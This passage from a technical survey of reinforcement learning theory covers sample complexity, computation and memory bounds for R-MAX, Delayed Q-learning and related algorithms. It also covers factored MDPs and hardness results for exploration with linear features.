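With m = 10⁸, the first term is 4×10¹⁰ and the second is 800,000, or 0.002% as much. The agent stays optimistic because its estimates start above the model's true values, and backups in any order never push them below those values. The accuracy condition also holds, since leftover errors of up to 0.005 per step add up to at most 0.05. The resulting bound matches R-MAX's, S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), apart from constants and logarithms.

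### Steps and backups in practice

Strehl and colleagues also tested all four algorithms. In one test environment, the agent chooses among six slot machines. Machine j pays 1.5^j with probability 1/j, so the machines that pay least often are the best. The table gives the average number of steps and backups each algorithm needed to collect a total reward of 15,000, using the best setting found for each. An agent that knew the best policy needed 9,213 steps, and one that acted at random needed 90,252.

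| | Steps, small model | Backups, small model | Steps, larger model | Backups, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | 12,129 | 8,761 | 11,286 | 336,384 |
| RTDP-RMAX | 13,118 | 5,618 | 11,127 | 4,438 |
| MBIE | 12,914 | 4,406 | 10,135 | 603,513 |
| RTDP-IE | 13,075 | 5,558 | 11,042 | 4,391 |

The larger model used up to 100 observations of each state-action pair. The small model used only three for MBIE and RTDP-IE, and the first m for R-MAX and RTDP-RMAX. With the larger model, RTDP-IE took 9% more steps than MBIE but made 137 times fewer backups. RTDP-RMAX took about the same number of steps as R-MAX but made 76 times fewer backups.

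With the small model, however, the incremental algorithms saved little or no computation, and MBIE made fewer backups than RTDP-IE. R-MAX's backup count rose from 8,761 to 336,384 because the larger model kept changing after pairs had become known, and R-MAX had to solve it again each time. In its standard form, R-MAX solves the model at most S times and then stops planning. RTDP-RMAX, as Strehl and colleagues first describe it, continues to make one backup on every step that uses a well-tried pair. In the grid, about two million such steps take as much computation as all of R-MAX's planning, unless the program skips backups that can't change anything. RTDP-RMAX reliably shortens the longest wait between two actions, but it doesn't reliably reduce total computation.

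In a second test, on random environments with 50 states and five actions, the algorithms that solved their models in full collected more reward per step but needed much more computation. In 2008, Strehl and Littman wrote that MBIE and MBIE-EB "greatly outperform" the incremental algorithms in practice in terms of reward. The 9% difference in the slot-machine test is smaller than that suggests, but the test had only seven states, so new information did not have far to spread.

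### The price of planning one step at a time

An agent that already knows its environment has nothing to learn, so any reward it loses under RTDP is due to incomplete planning. Strehl, Li and Littman proved in another paper from 2006 that a slightly modified RTDP satisfies a PAC condition. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies*, greatly improved on such results for episodes of H steps without discounting. They showed that an agent using RTDP loses at most SH² units of reward on average over any number of episodes. With probability at least 1−δ, the number of episodes in which its policy is more than ε below optimal is less than

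9SH² · ln(3SH/δ) / ε

For the grid with episodes of ten steps, the average loss is at most 10,000 units, and the limit on poor episodes is about 10 million. This limit grows as 1/ε, while the number of poor episodes that learning may require grows as 1/ε², so planning only one step at a time matters less as the user demands a smaller ε.

Efroni and colleagues then applied one-step planning to two algorithms that learn a model of their environment and normally solve the whole model before each episode. They measured performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with an optimal one. The regret bounds stayed the same up to constants and logarithms, and one of the bounds already matched the best possible rate. The computation per episode fell by a factor of S. In the grid, with five possible next squares and ten-step episodes, it falls from about 20,000 operations to 200.

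## Memory

An agent can compute very little on each step and still run out of memory. If it records its state, action and reward, it stores three numbers per step, which is well within any reasonable limit on computation. After a billion steps it has stored three billion numbers, and its memory use keeps growing without limit because the run never ends.

The PAC-MDP definition needs a separate limit on memory because it limits computation time only per step. A limit on total time would also limit memory, since a program that stops after a million operations cannot have written more than a million numbers. With only a per-step limit, memory could grow forever as the algorithm keeps running.

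### From a history to a summary

Strehl and colleagues formally define an algorithm as a function that takes the agent's entire history as input and returns an action, with no limit on memory. At step 5,000, the input contains the current state and the states, actions and rewards from the 4,999 earlier steps, and it gets longer with every step. To meet the polynomial bound on memory, a real agent has to replace this history with a summary that stays below a fixed size.

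R-MAX's summary consists mainly of counts of how often each next state followed each state-action pair. In the ten-by-ten grid, that makes 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 counts. The counts don't preserve the order of events, but the agent doesn't need it because of the Markov property.

The memory requirement is lenient because any polynomial bound satisfies it. R-MAX could store its first m observations of each state-action pair in a list instead of counting them. With m = 10⁸, the lists for the grid would hold 4×10¹⁰ entries in total, and R-MAX would still satisfy the definition. Zhang and colleagues mention a published algorithm whose memory grows as SAH⁴/ε², where H is the horizon. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 400 million numbers for the grid, or 10,000 times as many as R-MAX's counts. Reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies the memory by 100.

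### What one unit of memory holds

These figures follow Strehl and Li, who count every number as one unit of storage, whatever its length, and any calculation with two numbers as one operation. A counter that stops at 10⁸, for example, is one unit, although it needs 27 bits.

Counting each stored number as one unit of memory makes sense only if the numbers stay short. With rewards of 0 or 1, the grid has 800 combinations of state, action and reward, so three decimal digits can encode any of them. An agent that appended three digits to the same number at every step would store its whole history in one unit.

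A step counter is a milder case. Delayed Q-learning, the algorithm described below, stores the numbers of certain steps, and no polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ) limits how long these numbers get as the run continues. Strictly speaking, the algorithm therefore breaks the memory clause if memory is counted in bits. This hardly matters in practice, because a 64-bit counter lasts more than 500 years at a billion steps per second. A simple fix is to number the changes to the algorithm's estimates instead of the steps, since it uses step numbers only to check whether any estimate has changed since a certain moment. In the grid there can be at most 1.2 million changes, so 21 bits are enough.

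### Defining "model-free" by memory

Researchers usually call an algorithm model-based if it learns the transition probabilities and plans with them, and model-free if it learns values directly, as Q-learning does. Strehl and Li found it hard to turn this into a precise rule. Model-based algorithms generally keep some information about transitions, but it isn't obvious how much an algorithm may keep before it has a model. They therefore chose a definition they called "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". An algorithm is model-free if its memory is always

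o(S²A)

which means that its memory, as a share of the S²A entries in a full transition table, shrinks towards zero as the environment grows. Delayed Q-learning stores 5SA numbers, so its share is 5/S. That is 5% with 100 states and 0.05% with 10,000.

Strehl and Li wanted to show that an agent can learn efficiently without learning a model, but a sceptic might suspect that the agent stored a model in some other table. This definition rules that out, because an algorithm with far less memory than a transition table has no room for an accurate model of an arbitrary MDP.

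The definition also has odd consequences, because it depends only on how much an algorithm stores. A move in the grid can lead to at most five squares, so a version of R-MAX that stores only nonzero counts needs at most 2,000 of them. If every environment limited moves in this way, R-MAX would qualify as model-free without any change to how it learns or plans. The word "always" in the definition excludes it, because in other MDPs an action may lead to any state.

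A variant of Q-learning, the standard model-free algorithm, can still need a lot of memory. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, describe one that does because it has to store many correction terms.

Later papers have adjusted the definition of "model-free". *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the memory limit must hold regardless of the number of samples, which rules out keeping a growing log. *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret* (2020) allows memory to grow at most linearly with S. An algorithm that stores S^1.5 · A numbers would be model-free under the 2006 definition but not under the 2020 one.

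### Delayed Q-learning

Strehl and Li introduced Delayed Q-learning in the same paper and proved that it is PAC-MDP, which nobody had done for a model-free algorithm before. It differs from ordinary Q-learning mainly in that it waits for m samples before it changes an estimate. Besides m, it takes a small number ε₁ as an input. It works like this:

1. At the start, every estimate Q(s,a) is 1/(1−γ), or 10 in the grid, and every state-action pair has a LEARN flag that is on.
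2. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state, receives a reward r and moves to a state s′.
3. If the pair's flag is on, the agent adds r + γ·max_b Q(s′,b) to a running sum for that pair.
4. Once the sum contains m samples, the agent attempts an update. If the average of the samples is at least 2ε₁ below Q(s,a), the new estimate is the average plus ε₁. Otherwise the estimate stays as it is. In both cases the agent clears the sum and starts again.
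5. If an attempt fails and no estimate for any pair has changed since it began, the agent turns the pair's flag off. It turns the flag on again at its first visit to the pair after some estimate has changed.

The algorithm stores five tables: the estimates, the sums, the number of samples in each sum, the step at which each attempt began and the flags. It also stores the time of the latest change to any estimate.

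The earlier environment with one state shows how this differs from R-MAX. Action a always gives 0.5, action b gives 0.9 on average, and γ is 0.9. Suppose ε₁ = 1/300 and m is large enough to make the averages almost exact. The agent first tries a, whose estimate falls to about 9.50, and then b, whose estimate falls to about 9.90. Unlike R-MAX, the agent can't yet work out that always taking b is worth 9, because it calculated 9.90 from the old estimate of 10 for the next state. It needs m more samples to lower the estimate from 9.90 to 9.82, another m to lower it to 9.74, and so on.

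After seven updates, the estimate for b is slightly below the one for a, so the agent goes back to a for one more batch, which lowers a's estimate to about 9.06. It then returns to b and stays there. The estimate for b stops at about 9.07 after about 32 updates, when a further drop would be too small to pass the test. R-MAX needs one batch for each action, and Delayed Q-learning needs about 35 batches in total.

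### Why the updates work

Delayed Q-learning must meet the same three conditions as R-MAX: optimism, accuracy and bounded learning. In the proof, m is large enough that, with high probability, sampling error changes an average by less than ε₁.

Adding ε₁ to each new estimate keeps the agent optimistic by making up for sampling error. Every sample uses an estimate of the next state's value that is at least as high as the true optimal value, so only sampling error can bring the average below the true optimal value of the state-action pair.

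In the accuracy proof, a state-action pair counts as known if its estimate is at most 3ε₁ above the value that a backup with the true rewards and transition probabilities would give. If the gap is larger, sampling error can shrink the measured gap by at most ε₁, so the sample average is more than 2ε₁ below the estimate and the update succeeds.

An agent may need up to 2m visits to an outdated pair to correct its estimate. The current attempt can fail if it began while the estimate was up to date. But some other estimate must have changed since then, so the flag stays on and the next attempt succeeds.

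The flags keep the number of attempted updates finite, as the union bound requires. When a pair's flag is off, the algorithm cannot attempt to update that pair again until another pair's estimate changes, and the estimates can change only a limited number of times.

### Deriving the bound

An error of ε₁ on every step adds up to about ε₁/(1−γ), so ε₁ must be of order ε(1−γ), ignoring constants and logarithms.

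Each sample is a number between 0 and about 1/(1−γ), and its average has to be accurate to within ε₁. By Hoeffding's inequality this takes

m ≈ 1/(ε₁²(1−γ)²) = 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)

visits, or a million in the running example. This is R-MAX's threshold without the factor S. R-MAX has to estimate the probabilities of S next states for each pair, while Delayed Q-learning estimates one average.

Each estimate starts at 1/(1−γ), can't fall below 0 and drops by at least ε₁ every time it changes. It can therefore change at most

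1/(ε₁(1−γ)) ≈ 1/(ε(1−γ)²)

times, which is 1,000 in the example. With up to 2m visits to an outdated pair for each change, and SA pairs, the number of escapes and changes is at most about

ζ ≈ SA · 1/(ε(1−γ)²) · 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) = SA/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)

The general theorem multiplies ζ by 1/(ε(1−γ)²), as it did for R-MAX, and the result is

Õ( SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) )

In the grid this is 4×10¹⁴ poor steps. The algorithm stores 5SA numbers, or 2,000 in the grid. A step takes at most on the order of ln A operations, and the average number of operations per step approaches a constant as the run gets longer.

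### Linear and quadratic dependence on S

Delayed Q-learning's bound has one fewer factor of S than R-MAX's but an extra factor of 1/(ε(1−γ)²). In the running example that extra factor is 1,000, so Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only when there are more than 1,000 states. The table uses A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. For R-MAX, it includes only the memory for the transition table, which is nearly all of the algorithm's total.

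| States | Numbers stored, R-MAX | Numbers stored, Delayed Q-learning | Sample bound, R-MAX | Sample bound, Delayed Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 4×10¹³ | 4×10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 4 million | 20,000 | 4×10¹⁵ | 4×10¹⁵ |
| 10,000 | 400 million | 200,000 | 4×10¹⁷ | 4×10¹⁶ |

At eight bytes per number, R-MAX needs 3.2 gigabytes for 10,000 states and Delayed Q-learning needs 1.6 megabytes. For larger environments, this difference determines whether an algorithm can run at all. Ji and Li cite tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, which has 3²⁵ states, or about 850 billion. They consider that number manageable, but not its square.

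Strehl and Li acknowledged that their sample bound did not strictly improve on R-MAX's, but they called the tradeoff a net gain if the dependence on S and A matters most. That is less convincing for long horizons. With γ = 0.99, the extra factor is 100,000, so Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only in environments with more than 100,000 states.

R-MAX has the better bound in a large grid. When each action has only a few possible next states, R-MAX's bound loses a factor of S and is smaller than Delayed Q-learning's for any number of states. Most of Delayed Q-learning's memory advantage also disappears in this case if R-MAX stores only the counts above zero.

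Prior knowledge can favour Delayed Q-learning. If the user supplies an admissible heuristic U(s,a) as the starting estimates, R-MAX's bound depends on how many pairs have estimates high enough for the agent to try them, while Delayed Q-learning's, as Strehl and colleagues show, depends on how much too high the estimates are. If every U(s,a) in the grid is only 0.1 above the optimal value of its state, and Vmax is still 10, R-MAX's bound stays at 4×10¹³ because it still needs m visits to each pair. Delayed Q-learning's bound falls by a factor of 100, to 4×10¹², because each estimate has little room to fall.

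### Does acting well require an accurate model?

R-MAX's bound grows with S² because it has to learn an accurate model. Kakade had asked whether an agent needs one, and the lower bound known at the time left open whether a number of steps proportional to SA might be enough.

Kakade showed that, with a generative model, the number of samples an agent needs for each state-action pair grows only with the logarithm of S, the number of states. If there are a million states and an action can lead to any of them, a few thousand samples leave nearly all the next states unseen. Kakade calls the resulting table of probabilities a "terrible approximation" to the real one. But the agent can still choose well, because it needs only the average value of the next state, which a few thousand samples can estimate accurately.

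(An agent that stored only these samples and planned with them would have an explicit model. It would still count as model-free under the 2006 definition, because its memory grows only as SA ln S.)

The same argument fails for R-MAX because the values it plans with are not independent of the samples it uses to average them. R-MAX solves a new model whenever another state becomes known, and which states are known depends on what the agent has observed. Kakade tried to avoid this problem by requiring accuracy for every possible set of known states. There are 2^S such sets, and the union bound turns that number into ln 2^S, which is proportional to S, so the bound regains the factor of S that Kakade wanted to remove.

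Delayed Q-learning avoids the difficulty by using each batch of samples only once. The proof compares a batch with the value estimates from before the agent began to collect it, so those estimates can't depend on the samples. Some estimates may fall during collection, but this only lowers the new average and makes the update more likely to succeed. The algorithm therefore needs a fresh batch for every update, which accounts for the extra factor of 1/(ε(1−γ)²).

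In 2009 Strehl and colleagues conceded that Delayed Q-learning does, in one sense, have a model. Apart from the added ε₁, an update gives the same result as a backup with transition probabilities estimated from the last m visits. They call this a sparse model because m is far too small to estimate the probabilities well. The algorithm discards the model after using it once.

The answer to Kakade's question is therefore no, at least for the number of states. Strehl and colleagues' lower bound, which grows as S ln S, shows that no algorithm of the kind it covers can improve on this dependence. Szita and Szepesvári's MoR-MAX later also reached a linear dependence on S, but Ji and Li list its memory as S²A, so an algorithm can need fewer samples without needing less memory.

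### Later model-free algorithms

Later model-free algorithms have mostly kept memory proportional to SA while needing fewer samples. Oh and Iyengar added an exploration bonus to Delayed Q-learning and let it update before the m-th sample if the evidence is already clear. Their version needs seven tables instead of five and has the same bound.

The algorithm with which Zhang and colleagues matched the lower bound for small ε needs only memory of order SA and a constant amount of computation per step. Ji and Li state how small ε has to be:

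ε ≤ (1−γ)¹⁴/(S²A²)

In the grid this is about 6×10⁻²⁰, while values go up to 10. No user would ask for such accuracy, so that paper's practical result is its weaker bound, which holds for every ε.

Ji and Li's algorithm achieves the best possible growth rate of regret. According to their paper, it is the first model-free algorithm to do so with discounting. The guarantee begins only after about SA/(1−γ)¹³ steps, or 4×10¹⁵ in the grid. For a model-based algorithm with S²A memory, Ji and Li give a threshold of S³A²/(1−γ)⁴, or 1.6×10¹¹ in the grid. On these figures, the model-free algorithm reaches the optimal rate first only if there are more than about 16,000 states.

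For tasks with episodes of H steps, *Almost Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Reference-Advantage Decomposition* (2020) matched the regret of the best model-based algorithms. According to Ji and Li, this holds only after S⁶A⁴H²⁸ samples, which is more than 10⁴² for the grid with ten-step episodes. The algorithm in *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier* reduced the required number of samples to SA times a polynomial in H, and it uses memory of order SAH.

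*Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2025) removes the factor of ln S from the bound for Delayed Q-learning. It assumes that the environment has a measure of distance and that one action moves the agent at most one unit. Distant states then hardly affect each other's values, so the agent can learn in small neighbourhoods.

Their bound limits the time until the agent's value estimates are accurate, while the others limit the number of poor steps, so they aren't directly comparable. In the divided grid, no algorithm could satisfy such a bound for the squares behind the wall. Read literally, their definition also requires accuracy with probability 1−δ for each state separately, so with δ = 0.05, the estimates for five of the grid's 100 squares could be wrong on average. Part of the ln S in other bounds comes from requiring accuracy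 for all the states at once.

Two papers from 2026 stay closer to ordinary Q-learning. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* gives guarantees for the standard update without optimism, under two simple exploration rules. According to its introduction, no such guarantees existed before, although DQN, one of the most influential deep reinforcement learning algorithms, explores by taking occasional random actions. Guarantees for that kind of exploration have to depend on the environment, because the combination lock rules out a polynomial bound that holds for every MDP.

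*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns robust MDPs, where the goal is a policy that still works if the real transition probabilities differ somewhat from the ones the agent learned from. Its algorithm learns from a single run with memory of order SA. It needs close to the fewest possible samples to estimate the optimal values, apart from an extra factor of 1/(1−γ). Earlier work showed that ordinary Q-learning can't avoid this factor even in standard MDPs.

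Storing a model still has advantages. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent can often reuse its model for a new task without collecting more data, whereas a table of values is tied to one set of rewards. Model-based algorithms also reach the best possible sample complexity even when data are very scarce, both online and with a simulator, while many classical model-free methods do not. It is not yet known whether a model-free algorithm can match this in every case while still using less memory.

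## Problems where few samples suffice but computation is hard

In a finite table, a single algorithm can satisfy all three bounds in the definition, as R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning do. But those bounds are polynomial in the number of states, S, so they are too large to be useful when there are too many states to list. In that case, researchers look for bounds that are polynomial in the size of a shorter description of the environment. Often a modest number of samples is still enough, but no fast algorithm is known, and in some cases there is good evidence that none exists.

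### Factored MDPs

A factored MDP describes each state by the values of several variables. Take the control room with 30 on/off switches, and suppose there are four actions. Suppose also that each switch's next position depends only on the action and on the current positions of three switches. Each combination of switch and action then needs a small table with eight rows, so 960 rows describe the whole room. A full transition table would have about 4.6×10¹⁸ entries. The probability of moving from state x to state x′ is a product with one factor per switch:

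P(x′|x,a) = Π_i P_a(x′_i | u_i)

Here u_i stands for the current positions of the three switches that influence switch i.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) adapts E³ to such environments. The agent is told which variables influence which, but has to learn the probabilities. It counts uses of each row of the small tables rather than visits to each state. Every step uses one row for each of the 30 switches, so the agent learns about all of them at once. It can also predict what will happen in a state it has never seen, as long as it has learned the 30 rows that apply there.

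The original E³ represents everything unknown by one extra state, which a factored model can't easily include. Kearns and Koller instead give each variable one extra value, which the variable takes when an unknown row applies and then keeps forever. The agent exploits by planning with a model in which the extra value brings no positive reward, and explores by planning with one in which only the extra value is rewarded.

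This takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of table entries, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. As with E³, the guarantee in the discounted case is that the agent halts with a good policy for its current state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored-State MDPs* gives the result in Kakade's form, showing that a factored version of R-MAX acts near-optimally on all but a number of steps polynomial in the size of the compact description.

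These polynomials can be enormous. By Kearns and Koller's version of the simulation lemma, the agent has to use each row about (T²ℓ/ε)⁴ times, ignoring constants and logarithms, where T is the number of steps it plans ahead, ℓ is the number of table entries (1,920 in the control room, two per row) and ε is the allowed error in average reward. With T = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10²⁹ times. Kakade's threshold for ordinary R-MAX, which treats all billion states separately, is only about 10¹⁵ visits per state-action pair. With 300 switches, however, the factored threshold is about 10³³ and R-MAX's is about 10⁹⁶.

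For undiscounted rewards, the bound also depends on the mixing time, which can be exponential in the number of variables even if each depends on at most four others. Kearns and Koller show that the mixing time stays manageable when no large group of variables all influence one another, directly or indirectly. In two real models, with eight and ten variables, the largest such group had three or four members. Discounting avoids the problem because the horizon then depends only on γ.

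### Efficiency relative to an oracle

Kearns and Koller assume that the agent has a "black box" that finds a near-optimal policy for any factored MDP, and they count each use of it as a single step of computation. Computer scientists call such an assumed subroutine an oracle. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if all its computation outside the oracle takes polynomial time.

The oracle in this case must solve a computationally hard problem. Suppose each action flips one switch in a control room with 100 warning lights. Each light depends on three switches and goes out if at least one of them is in the right position for that light. The reward on each step is the share of lights that are out. An agent that knows all these rules has nothing left to learn, but it still has to find the switch positions that put out the most lights. This problem, maximum 3-satisfiability, is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time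 algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A computer can try every combination of positions for 30 switches, but 300 switches have about 2×10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many to try.

Kearns and Koller describe their theorem as reducing efficient learning to efficient planning. If there is a fast planner for a particular kind of factored MDP, learning in that kind of MDP is fast too, and any improvement in planning carries over to learning. Without a fast planner, the algorithm meets the PAC-MDP definition's bound on samples but not its bound on computation.

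Guestrin, Koller and colleagues note in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* that exact planning can take time exponential in the size of the MDP's description. They offer approximate planners that represent the value function as a weighted sum of simpler functions. The algorithm in *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* does not need a planning oracle. It learns in polynomial time if the true value function is such a weighted sum and each of the simpler functions depends on suitably few variables.

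### When only the optimal values are linear

Many environments have no known factored structure, so researchers often make an assumption about values instead. The agent receives d numbers, called features, for every state and action, and the optimal value is a weighted sum of them:

Q*(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a)

The agent knows the features φ but not the weights θ. In supervised learning, where a learner sees correct answers, finding such weights is linear regression, which takes few samples and little computation.

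*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) studies environments with two or three actions and deterministic transitions, in which both V* and Q* are linear in known features. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy is polynomial in the number of features and the horizon, however many states there are. Kane and colleagues proved that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a policy within 1/4 of optimal, unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever giving a false yes. If NP = RP, such algorithms would exist for thousands of problems for which nobody has found one.

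The proof turns a logic puzzle into an MDP. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each true or false, and 400 clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". At most one assignment of the variables makes every clause true, and the puzzle is to decide whether there is one. If there is, the MDP works like this:

1. Each state contains an assignment, and the agent starts with every variable false.
2. The agent sees the first clause that its assignment makes false. Each of its three actions flips one of the variables in that clause.
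3. The run ends when the agent reaches the solution or has taken H steps. It then receives a reward of 1 with probability g and otherwise nothing, where

g = (1 − (l + D)/(H + v))^r

In this formula, l is the number of steps taken, D is the number of variables that still differ from the solution, v is the total number of variables, and r is a whole number chosen in the proof.

The solution makes the displayed clause true and the agent's assignment makes it false, so they differ on at least one of its three variables. Some action therefore always reduces D by one. That action also increases l by one, so l + D stays the same, and the optimal value of a state is g.

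This value is linear in suitable features. With true as 1 and false as −1, D is (v − Σ w_i w*_i)/2, where w is the agent's assignment and w* is the solution. So g is a polynomial of degree r in the unknown entries of w*. If we treat each product of up to r of these entries as one unknown weight, V* is a weighted sum of at most 2v^r features.

Kane and colleagues then set H = v^r, which makes the reward almost useless as a hint. With v = 100 and r = 3, an agent has a million steps. It receives the reward with probability above 0.999 if it finds the solution in the first 100 steps, but at most one in a trillion if it runs out of time. A fast learner will almost certainly never see one of these late rewards, so a program can replace them with 0 and simulate the MDP without knowing the solution. Running a fast learner in this simulation would solve the puzzle quickly. For any polynomial bound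 on the learner's time, a large enough r works, because the number of features grows as v^r while the chance of a late reward shrinks roughly as v^(−r²). Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that puzzles with at most one solution have no fast randomized algorithm unless NP = RP.

An agent with unlimited computation needs few steps in this MDP. It can find an assignment that satisfies all the clauses it has seen and walk towards it. Whenever it sees a familiar clause on the way, one of the three flips brings it closer. Within 100 steps it either reaches the solution or sees a new clause, which it adds to its list. There are 400 clauses, so it needs at most 401 such walks, or about 40,000 steps. But before each walk it has to solve another satisfiability problem.

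The proof needs random rewards. If the agent received g itself as a deterministic reward, even a value of a trillionth would reveal the agent's exact distance from the solution. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) notes that the problem takes only order dH time when both transitions and rewards are deterministic. It proves that with random rewards, the computation time must grow exponentially in roughly the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller.

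This second result depends on a stronger conjecture, the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which is that randomized algorithms for 3-satisfiability need time exponential in the number of variables. This hypothesis could be false even if NP and RP are different. Nobody has proved or refuted either conjecture.

### Exploration and prediction

Hardness results of this kind can overstate how hard a problem is in practice. Training even modest neural networks to predict labels is intractable in the worst case, yet people do it every day. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, therefore ask whether reinforcement learning is still hard when prediction is easy.

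In a block MDP, the agent sees a rich observation, such as a camera image, instead of the state itself. Each image determines one of a small number of hidden states, but the agent knows only that the correct decoder from images to states belongs to some class Φ. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the horizon and log|Φ|, and doesn't depend on the number of possible images. If Φ contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ decoders, log₂|Φ| is only 1,000. But without further assumptions on Φ, the known algorithms take time polynomial in |Φ| itself.

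Golowich and colleagues compare exploration with regression, which here means predicting a number that depends on the hidden state. For any fixed polynomial in the quantities above, they construct a family of block MDPs in which learning to reach all the hidden states takes longer than regression by at least a factor of that polynomial. Regression needs to be easy only on data that an agent in one of these MDPs could collect.

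The proof assumes that a secret set of positions in a string of bits is hard to find from noisy samples. Each sample consists of a random string and one extra bit, which shows whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even. The extra bit is wrong almost half the time, with probability 1/2 − δ. Hard here means that the time needed to find the secret positions grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ.

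In a simplified version of the construction, each observation hides one bit of state behind such a code. In regression, the learner gets a label with each observation, so it faces the noise of only one observation. An explorer gets no labels and can only compare one observation with another, which combines the noise of both. With δ = 0.01, a single extra bit is right 51% of the time, but a comparison of two is right only 50.02% of the time. A polynomial number of additional samples can make up for this lower accuracy, but under the assumption, no polynomial amount of additional computation can.

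A second theorem covers agents that seek reward and have an oracle for regression. In some block MDPs, such an agent needs either exponential time or exponentially accurate predictions. Every fixed sequence of actions in these MDPs leads to the same distribution over hidden states, so the agent can't find any labels worth predicting. The theorem assumes that a sufficiently secure family of pseudorandom permutations exists. (These are scrambling functions that no fast program can tell from truly random ones.)

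Both assumptions are still unproved, and a proof of either would also show that P ≠ NP. A fast algorithm for the noisy code would refute the first, but breaking one particular cipher would not refute the second, because some other family might still be secure.

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, show that under a mild condition on Φ, an oracle that predicts from pairs of observations is both necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration of block MDPs in episodes. An agent can use this oracle to estimate, for example, which action led from one image to the next. If the agent can reset to any observation it has seen before, ordinary regression is enough, so resets can reduce the computation an agent needs as well as the experience. In low-rank MDPs, a more general class, they give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding form of regression is not enough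 even with such resets.

### Stronger assumptions, faster algorithms

The hardness result of Kane and colleagues leaves open whether a somewhat stronger assumption about linear values would make computation easy. One candidate is linear Bellman completeness, which requires not only the optimal values but also the backup of any linear function to be linear. Polynomial sample bounds have existed for this setting since 2020, but the algorithms that achieve them require solving optimization problems for which no efficient method is known.

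*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) explains why the usual forms of optimism fail. An exploration bonus is typically a quadratic function of the features, so adding it to a linear value makes the sum nonlinear, and the method depends on linearity. The alternative is to keep all the value functions that fit the data and act on the most favourable one, but finding that function is intractable.

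*Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for any constant number of actions, though its running time is exponential in that number. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) gave an algorithm that allows many actions but requires deterministic transitions. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, that algorithm also needs an oracle that searches over all states and actions for the most extreme feature vector.

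Mhammedi and colleagues removed this oracle. Their agent works through the steps of an episode in order. For each step, it collects a small set of policies whose feature vectors can be combined to give those of any other policy. It then uses data from these policies to estimate the rewards and plan. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when there are finitely many actions. It still requires deterministic transitions, but it allows random rewards. The MDPs that Kane and colleagues proved hard also have deterministic transitions and random rewards, so the stronger linearity assumption accounts for the difference in computational difficulty.

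Another assumption is that every policy's value is linear in the features. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that this has a practical advantage over Bellman completeness, because adding features never invalidates it but can invalidate Bellman completeness. Earlier algorithms for this setting needed either intractable computation or a simulator that could restart from states the agent had already visited. Ke and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm without a simulator, again for deterministic transitions. Their agent stops changing its policy at a state once it has enough data there, so returns recorded earlier remain valid for its current policy.

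This assumption can't be weakened very far. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assume linear values only for policies in a given class, and ask the agent to do nearly as well as the best policy in that class. If the class consists of policies that always take the action with the highest weighted score, the problem is NP-hard. If the policies instead choose actions at random according to their scores, solving the problem takes exponential time under the randomized exponential time hypothesis. Both results hold even with a generative model.

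### When even the sample bound is exponential

Without assumptions about the environment, the number of samples may limit the agent before computation does. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies a learner that is given a class of policies and must do nearly as well as the best one in it. "Agnostic" means that the learner assumes nothing about the environment, not even that the class contains an optimal policy.

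In classification, a learner can use each labelled example to test every rule in its class, so the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. An agent learns less from each attempt. Suppose it makes 50 choices between left and right, each sequence of choices leads to a different final state, and only one of these states gives a reward. The class contains one policy for each of the 2⁵⁰ sequences, and an attempt tests only the policy that makes exactly those choices. The agent therefore needs about 5.6×10¹⁴ attempts on average to find the reward, although the logarithm of the number of policies is only about 35.

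A generative model doesn't help, since the agent still has to examine the final states one by one. Li proves that, with such a model, the worst-case number of samples depends on the policy class's "spanning capacity", roughly the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step in a deterministic environment. In the example it is 2⁵⁰. In online learning, even a small spanning capacity does not guarantee efficiency.

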